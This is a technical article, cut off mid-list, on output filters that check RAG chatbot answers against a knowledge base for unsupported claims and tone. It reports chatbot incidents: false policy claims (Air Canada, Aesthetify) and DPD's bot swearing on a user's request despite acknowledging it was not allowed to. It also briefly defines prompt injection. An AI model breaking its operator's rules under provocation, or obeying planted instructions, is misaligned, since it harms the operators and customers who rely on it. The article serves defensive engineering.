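# Output-side filtering of language model responses for unsupported claims and style drift

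## What an output filter checks, and why

An output filter reads a language model's response before the user receives it and can pass, change or stop it. Businesses and public bodies use language models to answer questions about orders, policies and services. They usually want every answer to make only claims that their own records support, and to keep to the tone they have chosen.

Filters for hate speech or leaked personal data also check the model's output, but they can work largely from the words of the response. A filter for unsupported claims needs a body of facts to compare the response with, and a style filter needs a description of how the application's responses should sound.

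### How the application answers a question

An online shop's knowledge base, the documents its application treats as its source of facts, might contain three rules: items may be returned within 30 days of delivery, refunds go to the original card, and gift cards cannot be returned. A customer asks whether she can return a kettle and a gift card. In a common design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the application passes her question to a language model together with relevant passages from the knowledge base.

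1. Before anyone asks anything, the operator cuts the documents into passages and stores them in an index. This is often a vector database, which represents each passage as a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings lie close together.
2. When the question arrives, the application fetches the passages that lie closest to it. These are the retrieved context.
3. The application assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the retrieved context and the question. An input filter sits here and reads the prompt, with the retrieved text, before the model answers.
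4. The model writes a response.
5. An output filter reads the response, and the customer sees only what it lets through.

An input filter can check for abusive requests or for prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants in a prompt or document to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. The question about the kettle contains neither, and the retrieved passage is the right one, so any fault in the answer first arises at step 4.

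*PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki et al., 2025) describes a family of Polish language models and a program called Guard that checks both the user's requests and the model's responses. For RAG, the team uses a prompt that lists the retrieved documents by number and tells the model to answer only from them, not from prior knowledge. The model must also cite the documents it uses and return a fixed apology if they do not contain the answer. These instructions do not enforce the behaviour they ask for, because the model receives them as text like the rest of the prompt.

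### Faults of fact and faults of style

Suppose the shop's assistant replies: "You can return the kettle within 30 days of delivery. We will refund your card within 48 hours. Gift cards can be returned too."

A claim is one statement in a response that a reader can check on its own. The knowledge base supports the claim in the first sentence and the claim in the second that refunds go to the card, but it contains nothing about how fast the money arrives. The 48-hour figure is therefore an unsupported claim, meaning one that the reference text does not establish, whether or not it is true. The last sentence is worse because it makes a contradicted claim, which is an unsupported claim that the reference text rules out.

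The shop may in fact pay refunds within 48 hours. A filter that compares responses with the knowledge base cannot know this, and it would be right to flag the sentence anyway, because the operator has put nothing on record that commits the shop to that promise. The same limitation can work against the operator. If the shop cut its return period to 14 days and nobody updated the documents, the filter would pass "30 days" and flag the correct answer. What it measures is agreement with the knowledge base, which is only as good a guide to the truth as the people who maintain it make it. (Whether a passage supports a claim is also sometimes open to dispute, even between careful readers.)

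A second reply is rude but states the shop's policy correctly: "Even you can manage this. Send the kettle back within 30 days of delivery and the refund goes to the card you paid with. And no, genius, gift cards cannot be returned." A claim checker, which is any method that decides whether a reference text supports a claim, should pass every statement about the policy, but the shop would still not want a customer to read the reply. The first reply is polite throughout but wrong in two places.

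To catch the second reply, the filter needs a style profile, a measured description of how the application's approved responses are written. Style drift is departure from that profile, in one response or gradually over many. Almost anyone would recognise the insulting reply, but gradual drift is harder to notice because no single reply stands out when an assistant grows slightly more chatty with each model update.

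### Why the right passage is not enough

In the example, the search worked, and all three rules were in the prompt when the model wrote "48 hours". The usual explanation is that a model draws on both the retrieved context and what it learned in training, without keeping them apart. Its training data will include a great deal about how shops handle returns, often with a promise of a refund within some number of hours or days. A passage in the prompt shifts the probabilities of the next token, but training still affects them.

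Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, state this as a conjecture and then try to measure it. Suppose that the retrieved documents are relevant, correct and sufficient. The conjecture is that a response is more likely to be a hallucination (here, a statement that the documents do not support or that they contradict) when the model's use of internal knowledge far exceeds its use of the context. To estimate context use, E, they compute the model's probabilities for the next token twice, once with the retrieved documents and once with random, irrelevant ones. If the swap barely changes the probabilities, the documents were doing little work. To estimate the use of internal knowledge, I, they look inside the model, which processes text in a stack of layers, and read off which token each layer would favour if processing stopped there. The later the layers settle on the final token, the more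 information they take the model to have added from its own store. The score for each token is then

λ·I − (1 − λ)·E,

where λ sets the balance between the two signals, and the score for a response is the average over its tokens.

On HalluRAG, one of their two test collections, this score reached an AUROC above 0.9 with all four models they tried. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated response scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. This result is good evidence that the balance between the two sources is related to the errors, but weaker evidence about their cause. Yeh and colleagues tested whether their measures behave as they should and found, for instance, that the internal-knowledge score rises when the model has to answer without any documents. But layers might also settle late because a question is hard,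 for example when the answer is spread across two passages. The models were also small and open (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, with 7 to 13 billion parameters), so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current systems.

Errors can also start in the sources, when content from a passage about one thing ends up in a statement about another. Two recent German cases seem to be examples of this.

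### Documented cases

The best-known example of a contradicted claim comes from a chatbot on Air Canada's website. In November 2022 it told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that a traveller could apply for the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, even after flying. The airline's own bereavement travel page ruled out claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages. The case illustrates the error and who can be held liable for it, but it is not evidence about language models because Air Canada never disclosed what kind of chatbot it used.

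A case from 2025 is a cleaner example of a claim that was merely unsupported. On 3 April, a user asked the chatbot of Aesthetify, a German provider of cosmetic treatments, whether its two managing doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and the chatbot answered yes. Neither had completed specialist training, and the company had never claimed otherwise on its website, according to the judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that sued. The company maintained that the chatbot had used only website texts and FAQs in a vector database, and that none of these contained the error. However, the website had advertised other doctors who did hold specialist titles. The chatbot may have wrongly applied their title to the managing doctors, though nobody in the case established how the answer arose.

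To fix the problem, the company instructed the model to answer neutrally when a question contained *Facharzt*, the German word for a medical specialist, and added a keyword filter that suppresses the word in the chatbot's responses. This keyword filter is the simplest kind of output filter. It stops the false sentence about the two managing doctors, but it would also stop a true sentence about a colleague who is a specialist.

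A larger case followed in 2026 and involved Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results and link parts of their text to web pages. According to the complaint, searches in January that paired a Munich publishing house's name with the German word for "scam" produced summaries that accused it of luring customers into subscriptions and of switching names. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that a Munich court granted an interim injunction on 28 May, on the grounds that the overview contained assertions found nowhere in the pages it cited. The court found that Google's system had confused the publisher and a subsidiary with other companies, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). Google denied any fault, arguing that the statements did rest on third-party pages, including customer reviews and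 forum complaints (LG München I, 2026). The two sides were in effect arguing about whether a set of sources supports a claim, which a claim checker has to decide automatically.

The standard example of a fault of style is the chatbot of the parcel firm DPD. In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a customer who could get no help with a missing parcel, asked the chatbot to write a poem about its own uselessness and then to swear. It did both, although it had acknowledged that it was not allowed to swear (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings*). DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI component.

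In 2026, Olive, the assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, began telling shoppers about its "mother". The language model probably didn't generate these lines. The University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026) relays company comments suggesting that they were scripts several years old, which an older part of the system triggered when a user typed something resembling a birth date. A filter applied only to the model's output would have missed them. To catch such lines, the system has to check every message at the point of delivery, whether or not the model generated it.

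The operators in the Canadian and German cases all argued in some form that the machine's words were not theirs, and all lost. The Canadian tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. Aesthetify similarly argued that people know chatbots make mistakes, but the Higher Regional Court of Hamm answered that many consumers place particular trust in computer-generated answers. The court added that even under a more lenient standard the company should have acted before launch, because patients were bound to ask about specialist titles and the speed of the later repair showed that prevention was easy. The court did not decide whether an operator is also responsible for errors that a user provokes with a loaded question, which is closer to what happened at DPD.

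The law is not settled. The Hamm ruling was not final as of June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), and Google was preparing its appeal that same month. Still, DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reads the Canadian and Hamm decisions as a possible move towards strict liability in effect, and notes that California has already barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Moffatt's damages were small, but both German injunctions allow fines of up to €250,000 for each further violation.

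### Counting a filter's mistakes

A filter that blocks every response would have prevented all of these incidents, and would be useless. Judging a filter therefore means counting two kinds of mistake, the violations it misses and the acceptable responses it flags. Each of the latter is a false positive. Suppose the shop runs a filter on 1,000 responses and has people check every one of them afterwards, with these invented results:

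| | Real violation | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Four measures follow from the table.

- The base rate is the share of all items that are real violations: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- Recall is the share of real violations that the filter flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable items that the filter flags: 45 of 900, or 5%.
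- Precision is the share of flagged items that are real violations: 80 of 125, or 64%.

People often confuse the last two. A false-positive rate of 5% means that the filter flags one in twenty acceptable responses, not that one in twenty flags is wrong. In the table, more than a third of the flags are wrong because acceptable responses outnumber violations nine to one.

Published results often include only some of these figures, so readers have to work out the rest. Kocoń and colleagues report a precision of 0.913 and a recall of 0.936 for Guard's detector of harmful content, on a test set of 3,461 unsafe and 3,441 neutral texts. The detector therefore caught about 3,240 of the unsafe texts and wrongly flagged about 310 of the neutral ones, a false-positive rate of roughly 9%. Its precision would be lower in an application where violations are rarer than in this test set, about half of which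 was unsafe.

A filter's measured accuracy also depends on whether one counts responses or claims. Suppose a filter reads the shop's first reply, flags the sentence about 30 days and passes the other two. This is a success if one counts responses, because the filter stopped a reply that does contain violations. But counting by claim gives one false positive and two misses.

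## Defining an unsupported claim and splitting a response into claims

The 48-hour promise was an easy case because the shop's knowledge base contained nothing about how fast refunds arrive. Harder cases depend on what text counts as evidence, which verdicts the checker can return, and how much of the response each verdict covers. Someone has to decide these things before choosing a detector, and two teams that decide differently can reach opposite verdicts on the same reply without either making a mistake.

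### Choosing the reference

The narrowest reference for checking claims is the retrieved context. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, describe a system that checks RAG answers against this context alone, because they treat an operator's documents as the authoritative record. A model's memory is poor evidence for details such as whether a subscription includes priority support, which vary between plans and change over time. The restriction also simplifies audits, because a reviewer can check any verdict by reading the passages the model received.

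Checking only against the retrieved context has a drawback when the search misses a relevant page. Suppose the shop also has a delivery page that promises free postage on returns, but the search for the kettle question fetches only the returns page. If the assistant adds that return postage is free, a checker limited to the retrieved context flags the claim even though the shop has published it, while a checker that searches the whole knowledge base finds the delivery page and passes the claim. The second verdict serves the customer better, but an engineer may still want the first, since a model that guessed correctly about postage could guess wrongly about something else.

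Searching an entire reference is hard. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people check generated biographies against Wikipedia. They wrongly marked as unsupported a claim that Zamfir Arbore was on the staff of the newspaper *Românul*, because the fact was on the newspaper's page and not on his. A wider reference also contains more documents that disagree with each other. Min and colleagues assume that their source does not contradict itself, which is roughly true of Wikipedia but not of a shared drive that holds both last year's returns policy and the current one.

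Many assistants also use tools to look things up, for example in an order database. If the reference leaves out the tool results, the filter will flag every correct statement about a customer's own order. Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHACE*, built a dataset of responses written after a tool call. Its error classes include values that the tool output contradicts, added content that the output does not support, and references to actions that no available tool can perform. "I have booked a courier for your kettle" might contradict no document, but if no tool can book couriers, the list of tools is evidence against it. The audit instructions in *SALMONN-duo* (2026), written for customer-support conversations, accept the policy, the dialogue and the tool results as evidence. They forbid the judge to assume hidden database contents or to infer that an unrecorded action took place.

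Papers differ on whether the user's own statements can support a claim. *TEA-Bench* (2026), which tests emotional-support assistants, counts a detail as grounded if the user mentioned it earlier. The judge prompt in *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) excludes the question from the background information. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which covers clinical answers that quote guidelines, the judge uses the question to identify whom a claim is about and does not penalise the claim for a condition that the question already supplies, but never treats the question as evidence. This seems the right rule for the shop. The assistant may accept a customer's statement that she has a kettle, but if she writes "since you offer 60-day returns", her words must not count as evidence of a 60-day policy.

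### Four labels and the hard cases

TRIVIA+, a benchmark that Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) present in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, pairs questions and reference articles with answers from three language models. Annotators gave each sentence of an answer one of four labels:

- **Supported**: the article backs the sentence, as the shop's rules back "You can return the kettle within 30 days of delivery."
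- **Contradicted**: the sentence conflicts directly with the article, as with "Gift cards can be returned too."
- **Not mentioned**: the article neither confirms nor refutes the sentence. The 48-hour refund belongs here.
- **Supplementary**: the sentence adds something that does not bear on the question, such as a remark that the answer reflects the model's understanding of the article.

Sentences labeled "supported" or "supplementary" count as faithful, and those labeled "contradicted" or "not mentioned" count as violations. When several labels fit equally well, "contradicted" takes precedence over the rest, and "not mentioned" takes precedence over "supported". The scheme closely follows *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), where the fourth label covers any sentence that needs no factual attribution, including opinions.

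Judges tend to treat a lack of evidence for a claim as evidence against it. *LLMpedia* (2026) includes a hard rule that missing evidence never refutes a claim, because a naive judge without the rule labels too many claims false. An exception seems reasonable for a business when a page gives what is plainly a complete list of the countries the shop delivers to, since a claim that it delivers to any other country contradicts the list.

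**True but absent facts.** One TRIVIA+ answer called Pete Docter the chief creative officer of Pixar. He is, but the article quoted him without giving his title, so the correct label is "not mentioned". Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put the underlying choice formally. Write R ⊨ c when the reference R establishes claim c. Then an answer is a violation

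- under reference faithfulness, if it contains any claim c for which R ⊨ c does not hold;
- under factual correctness, if it contains any claim that R contradicts, or any specific claim that is false.

A correct answer with a true extra detail fails a test of faithfulness but passes a test of factual correctness. To see which test automated judges apply, Valjakka and colleagues had a person label 900 answers for factual correctness, then ran seven LLM judges, which are general language models prompted to check answers. Of the 499 answers the person accepted, GPT-5.4 flagged 381 when the prompt was worded for faithfulness and 76 when it was worded for factual correctness. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 84 and 54, respectively.

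Many of the 381 flags would be correct in a filter meant to enforce faithfulness. The reference answers were also short, so almost any elaboration went beyond them, which should happen less often with full passages. However, two strong models interpreted the same loosely worded instruction very differently, and that finding does carry over to filtering. An operator should define the criterion explicitly in the prompt and use the same one to label the test examples.

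**Common knowledge.** The TRIVIA+ guidelines let annotators look up general terms and concepts, but not specific events, dates or people. Under this rule, a checker may use the fact that a kettle is an electrical appliance to apply a policy on electrical goods. The line between general and specific knowledge is not always clear. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an item whose label depends on whether the reader knows that "Red Devils" and "United" are the same football club. Models treated the names as equivalent and labelled the statement supported, while a human annotator who didn't know this might not.

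**Arithmetic.** A number calculated from sourced numbers counts as supported if the reference contains every input. For example, "you have until 2 April" follows from the 30-day rule and a delivery date of 3 March, but only if the reference includes the order record that gives that date. In one TRIVIA+ example, the claim is that the US water polo team scored on three of its five extra-player shots, but the article breaks off after the three. The correct label under the guidelines is "not mentioned", although a reader might mistake the 5 in the article's final score of 5–4 for the number of shots. Rounding also causes disputes, such as whether 1,000.3 in a document supports a claim of 1,000.

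The grounding prompt in *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) is deliberately lenient and allows a specific instance to support a general claim. That may be adequate for matching claims with relevant documents, but it is dangerous for policies. A rule that kettles are returnable would then support "everything we sell is returnable", which the gift-card rule contradicts. Applying a general rule to a particular item is safer, provided the checker is also given the exceptions.

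**Hedged statements.** "I think refunds take about 48 hours" is still unsupported, but *HalluScore* (2026) classes a wrong answer given with expressed uncertainty as an error, not a hallucination, because the model does not present it as fact. That distinction is useful for studying models but helps the shop less, since a customer may plan around the 48 hours anyway. A better rule for a filter is to keep the hedge as part of the claim and check whether the reference supports the whole claim.

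**Refusals and omissions.** *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) counts a refusal as faithful when the context does not contain the answer, and does not count omissions as hallucinations. But "we have no rule about gift cards" is false if the knowledge base contains such a rule, and a checker that passes every refusal would miss the error. Omissions can also mislead, for instance if a customer asks about returning a gift card and the assistant explains the returns policy without mentioning that gift cards are excluded. Ivanov and colleagues classify omissions separately. Every sentence in such a reply may be supported, so an operator who wants to catch omissions needs a separate check for completeness.

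If the article itself is clearly wrong, the TRIVIA+ guidelines tell annotators to accept a statement that repeats the error.

### Response, sentence, claim or span

A checker can apply these labels to units of different sizes. For the shop's first reply the results are as follows.

| Unit | Items to label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 1 | Contradicted |
| Sentence | 3 | One supported, one not mentioned, one contradicted |
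| Atomic claim | 4 | Two supported, one not mentioned, one contradicted |
| Exact span | The words at fault | "within 48 hours", and either "can" or the whole last sentence |

A verdict on the whole response is enough to decide whether to send it, but not to identify what to fix. Sentences are easy to separate automatically, but they often mix supported and unsupported claims, as the shop's second sentence does. Min and colleagues counted an average of 4.4 pieces of information per ChatGPT sentence, and 40% of the sentences contained both supported and unsupported pieces.

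Exact spans would let a filter cut only the offending words, but people disagree about where a span ends. Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, combined six datasets of human-marked spans and found that some mark as few words as possible while others mark long stretches. GPT-5-mini's spans overlapped with 7,542 of the 10,066 human-marked spans, or 75%. On average, its spans were 23 words longer than the human ones when it marked too much and 31 words shorter when it marked too little. Splitting a response into claims avoids most of this problem. If each claim keeps a link to the sentence it came from, as in the system of Yu and colleagues, the filter can still show a reviewer which sentence contains the unsupported claim.

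### Splitting the reply

Min and colleagues set the pattern for checking by claim. They define an atomic fact as a short sentence that conveys one piece of information, break a text into such facts, and check each against the chosen source. The score for a response y is

f(y) = (number of atomic facts in y that the source supports) ÷ (number of atomic facts in y).

The shop's reply scores 2 ÷ 4, or 50%, but this percentage depends on how the reply is split. If the splitter also extracted "the shop accepts returns" and "the shop gives refunds", the same reply would score 4 ÷ 6, or 67%. For a filter, the individual verdicts are more useful than the average, because a wrong promise is harmful however many correct statements surround it.

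A claim that leaves its sentence may also lose its meaning. Decontextualisation repairs this by replacing pronouns with names and restoring conditions from the surrounding text. Claimify, an extractor from Microsoft Research that Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) introduce in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, combines the two operations. It takes one sentence at a time, along with the question and nearby sentences, and a language model carries out three steps:

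1. *Selection.* The model discards sentences that contain nothing verifiable and trims opinion from the others.
2. *Disambiguation.* It looks for wording with more than one reading and rewrites the sentence if the context settles the matter. If readers would probably not agree on the reading, Claimify drops the sentence.
3. *Decomposition.* It splits what remains into claims that can stand alone, with inferred context in brackets.

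Worked by hand in this style, the reply yields four claims:

1. The customer can return the kettle (to the shop) within 30 days of delivery.
2. The shop will refund the customer's card (for the returned kettle).
3. The shop will refund the returned kettle within 48 hours (of receiving it).
4. The customer can return gift cards (to the shop).

The bracketed text in the third claim is a guess, because the reply gives no starting point for the 48 hours. Claimify might classify the sentence as unresolvable and extract no claims from it, even though part of it is clear. That makes sense in research, where a misreading would distort the results, but a filter that did the same would send the invented deadline to the customer unchecked. A filter should hold such a sentence for review or test each plausible reading. In this case, the shop's documents support none of the readings.

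Other bad splits produce false flags. A splitter that cuts too finely might extract "the customer has bought a kettle", which no shop document mentions. The filter would then flag a harmless reply unless the customer's own account of her purchase counts as support. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that splitting has no natural stopping point, since a sentence about a plastic bag ban in California can be reduced to "California exists".

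A poor split can also hide errors. If the second sentence stays whole, the checker may find the rule about refunds to the original card and pass the deadline along with it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that its system repeatedly treated a statement with several parts as one unit and accepted it on partial evidence. Errors can also be hidden when a claim loses what a pronoun refers to. If the assistant had written "Gift cards? You can return those too", a splitter might extract "the customer can return those", and the general rule about items would appear to support it. To prevent such errors, Yu and colleagues tell their splitter to keep negations, quantities, times and expressions of possibility. They also hide the retrieved context from it so that the evidence cannot influence how it words the claims.

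Adding context back to a claim means that it again contains more than one fact, so it is unclear which part the checker should verify. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) raise this problem in *DnDScore* and propose giving the checker the small claim with its context but having it judge only the claim. Claimify's brackets could serve the same purpose by marking what the extractor inferred.

Metropolitansky and Larson tested four claim extractors, all run with GPT-4o, on answers from Microsoft Copilot. The source text entailed 99% of Claimify's claims, so Claimify rarely invented anything. But its claims covered only 87.6% of the verifiable details, missing about one in eight. VeriScore matched Claimify on entailment but covered only 56.1% of the details. Coverage matters for a filter because any detail the extractor skips passes unchecked, and entailment scores don't measure these omissions.

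It is less certain whether splitting improves verdicts. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, calls the evidence mixed and found no criterion that guarantees a split preserves truth. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) offers a plausible explanation for the conflict, which is that splitting helps only when each smaller claim has its own matching evidence and reliable labels. Yu and colleagues compared splitting sentence by sentence with splitting the whole answer at once. On question answering, the sentence method raised recall from 83.0% to 89.2% and lowered precision from 75.5% to 73.5%. This trade-off is modest, and being able to link each claim back to its sentence is probably the stronger reason to choose the sentence method.

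### How far people agree

Every accuracy figure for a checker depends on human labels, and TRIVIA+ shows how hard these are to produce. Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators in two rounds and audited their work. Afterwards, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time. If annotators erred independently, two who agreed would be right about 92% of the time with only two possible labels, and more often with four. The shortfall suggests that annotators tend to mislabel the same sentences, which limits how much extra votes can help.

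For the first third of the data, two annotators labelled each item. If they disagreed, two more voted, and if no label then had three votes, another two voted. For the rest, the team used a statistical model of each annotator's errors to identify and remove the weakest annotators, then collected three votes on every item. Each item received the majority label. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.46 on items with three independent votes.

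Chen and colleagues then gave each response the strictest label that any of its sentences had received. One answer about the Battle of Gettysburg stated the dates and called the battle the turning point of the war, and the article supported both claims. The answer also mentioned "over 50,000 casualties", which was not in the article, so the whole response counted as unfaithful. By this rule, 1,123 of the 3,224 responses were violations. The rule suits a filter that must stop any unsupported promise, but one mislabelled sentence can make a good response count as a violation, and this risk grows with the number of sentences.

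Agreement is higher on easier material. Two annotators in the study by Valjakka and colleagues reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 on short answers, and pairs of annotators in the biography study agreed on 88% to 96% of atomic facts, depending on the model. TRIVIA+ articles average 9,300 characters, and the longest has 94,000. Annotators can understandably miss details in texts that long, and such misses are common. Yu and colleagues report that when other researchers re-annotated 408 responses from RAGTruth, a widely used benchmark, the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865.

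Whether a document supports a claim can remain ambiguous even after careful review. Seo and colleagues examined 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and used language models to flag 344 suspicious ones for people to inspect. Two annotators initially agreed on only 52.4% of the flagged items. After further review, the team judged 117 items mislabelled and 159, or 9.1% of the full set, ambiguous. In the largest group of ambiguous items, 38%, the document gave incomplete or indirect information, such as a surname where the claim gives a full name.

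Practice does help with the rest. Metropolitansky and Larson had three people decide which sentences contain a factual claim. Agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale similar to kappa, was 0.44 in the first practice round and 0.72 after two rounds in which the annotators discussed their differences. An operator can practice the same way on a few dozen of its own responses before asking any model to apply the labels.

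## Methods for checking claims against a knowledge base

Once a response is split into claims, the filter compares each one with the shop's documents. Methods can compare anything from single numbers to whole sentences to logical formulas, and the errors a method typically makes depend on what it compares. All of them can be tried on the claim "The shop will refund the returned kettle within 48 hours." The shop's three rules cover the return period, the original card and gift cards. None of them gives a time for refunds, so the correct verdict is "not mentioned".

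### Exact lookup and entity verification

The simplest check is a program that picks out items with a fixed form, such as product codes, legal citations, prices or phone numbers, looks each one up in a list, and flags any that are missing. It uses no language model and takes milliseconds. It suits product codes very well, because a code either is in the catalogue or isn't. For the 48-hour claim, the program extracts "48 hours", finds that the only duration in the rules is 30 days, and flags the claim.

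The verdict is right, but only because the number appears nowhere in the rules. If the assistant had promised a refund "within 30 days", the lookup would have found 30 days in the returns rule and passed the claim, although that rule concerns something else. "Gift cards can be returned too" would also pass, since it contains no number or code. The program wrongly flags a correct fact when the response states it in a form the program does not convert, such as "thirty days" or "720 hours".

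Entity verification also looks at the text around the match. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, take each name, number and noun phrase in a response, find the stretch of retrieved text most relevant to it, and score the match in three ways:

- **Identity** is 1 if either string contains the other, and otherwise a measure of how many words they share.
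- **Meaning** is the similarity of their embeddings, which the next method uses on its own.
- **Consistency** is |N(s) ∩ N(e)| ÷ |N(s) ∪ N(e)|, where N(s) is the set of numbers in the phrase and N(e) is the set of numbers in the evidence.

The support for the phrase is a weighted sum of the three, and consistency counts most when the phrase is a number. The method then subtracts a penalty if simple patterns detect an outright conflict, such as mismatched dates. For "48 hours", consistency is 0 no matter which of the three rules is used as evidence.

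To catch accidental matches, Jia and colleagues recompute the support after small changes to the evidence, such as removing punctuation and symbols, and record the lowest value. One change removes the strongest passage. This seems risky for business policies, because a tidy knowledge base states each rule only once. If the returns rule is removed, the correct answer "30 days" loses its support.

In the main experiments, these scores serve only to label training examples for a language model, which learns to repeat an answer with marks around the unsupported entities. Checking an answer then takes roughly as much computation as generating it a second time.

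### Embedding similarity

An embedding model produces the vectors that a RAG application uses to find passages. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when the texts have little in common. A filter can therefore score a response r by its distance from the closest retrieved passage d:

S(r) = 1 − max over d of cos(v(r), v(d)),

where v is the embedding model. A high score means that no passage resembles the response. The check is cheap because a RAG application already has vectors for its passages and only needs to compute one more for the response.

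A text can resemble a passage without following from it. "We will refund your card within 48 hours" is very close to the rule that refunds go to the original card because both are about refunds and cards, so the claim gets a low score and passes. The method is especially weak on numbers. "You can return the kettle within 30 days of delivery" and the same sentence with "90 days" differ in one word out of ten. Embedding models learn mainly to place texts on the same subject close together, so the two vectors nearly coincide and both lie close to the returns rule. No threshold can reliably pass one sentence and flag the other.

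Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested how well embeddings preserve numbers. They wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gives Alice a 20% stake and the other gives her 5%. An embedding model succeeds if the question's vector is closer to the correct answer's vector than to the wrong one's. Across 13 models and 18 ways of writing the numbers, the average success rate was 54%, against 50% for guessing. For two-digit whole numbers, such as the 30 in "30 days", it was 52.5%.

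This task is harder than noticing a changed digit, because the vectors must also reflect that 20 is more than 15. The task doesn't directly measure how far apart the vectors for the 30-day and 90-day sentences are. Still, a filter would need that distance to be reliably large, and these results give little reason to expect that.

Embedding similarity can detect responses that are off topic. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) combined it with two related measures into one score. When Sinha used answers to other questions as the false answers, they averaged 0.49 and the faithful answers averaged 0.11. On a set where ChatGPT wrote false answers that stayed on topic, the false answers averaged 0.33 and the faithful ones 0.30.

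### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability of each of three outcomes: the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. This task, called natural language inference (NLI), is much closer to claim checking than measuring similarity is, and its outcomes correspond to "supported", "contradicted" and "not mentioned".

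To score a whole response, the filter pairs every sentence with every passage. It keeps the best entailment probability for each sentence, because one supporting passage is enough, and then takes the lowest of these values, because one unsupported sentence is enough to make the response a violation. In Sinha's notation, slightly simplified, the score for a response with sentences r₁, r₂ and so on is

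S(r) = 1 − min over j of max over d of P(d entails rⱼ).

With invented probabilities, the shop's reply might look like this:

| Sentence | Returns rule | Refund rule | Gift-card rule | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You can return the kettle within 30 days of delivery. | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| We will refund your card within 48 hours. | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Gift cards can be returned too. | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

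The lowest value in the last column is 0.20, so the response scores 0.80. The 48-hour sentence gets 0.35 because the refund rule supports half of it. A less accurate model might give it 0.6, and a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would then pass the invented deadline. Splitting the sentence into claims first should prevent this. The gift-card sentence gets 0.20 from the general rule about items, even though another rule contradicts it. This is a weakness of the formula, which ignores the contradiction probability.

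Taking the maximum over passages also prevents the filter from combining evidence from different passages. For example, "You have until 2 April" follows from the 30-day rule and the delivery date in the order record, but neither entails it alone, so the filter flags a correct sentence. Taking the minimum over sentences makes false alarms more likely in long responses. If the model wrongly gives 2% of supported sentences a low score, and these errors are independent, a ten-sentence response in which every sentence is supported has about an 18% chance of receiving at least one low score.

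The amount of computation grows with the number of pairs. Checking three sentences against three rules takes nine runs of the model, and checking twenty sentences against ten passages takes 200. Each run is fast because common entailment models have only a few hundred million parameters.

Long documents cause another problem, because entailment models mostly learn from pairs of single sentences. *HALT-RAG* (Goswami and Kurra, 2025) cuts the source and the response into windows of 320 tokens and scores each pair of windows with two entailment models. A small classifier then combines these scores with simple features, such as length and word overlap, into one probability. The windows do not overlap, so the system cannot detect an inconsistency that spans a boundary. If the shop's page stated the general rule at the end of one window and the gift-card exception at the start of the next, a sentence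 that depended on both would be hard to judge. Goswami and Kurra did not measure the running time, but they warn that running two large models on many windows could be slow.

Goswami and Kurra also removed parts of the system to test how much each contributed. On summaries, leaving out the entailment probabilities lowered F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, by 4.5 points, and leaving out the contradiction probabilities lowered it by 2.1. Lack of support was therefore a more useful signal than contradiction, though they note that their test set may contain more unsupported statements than contradictions.

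### Trained checkers

General entailment datasets rarely contain the errors that language models make in long answers, such as one false detail in an otherwise correct sentence, so several teams have trained small models specifically to check responses.

*MiniCheck* (2024) introduces a model of the same name that takes a document and a sentence and returns a score between 0 and 1. The sentence counts as supported if the score exceeds 0.5 for at least one document. The best version is a 770-million-parameter language model, Flan-T5, which the team trained on 35,000 examples. About 21,000 of these were examples from ANLI, an existing entailment dataset, that earlier models had got wrong. The team generated the other 14,000 with GPT-4.

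The first method starts with a claim written by a person, such as "The shop refunds the card within 48 hours."

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into facts, one of which is the 48-hour limit.
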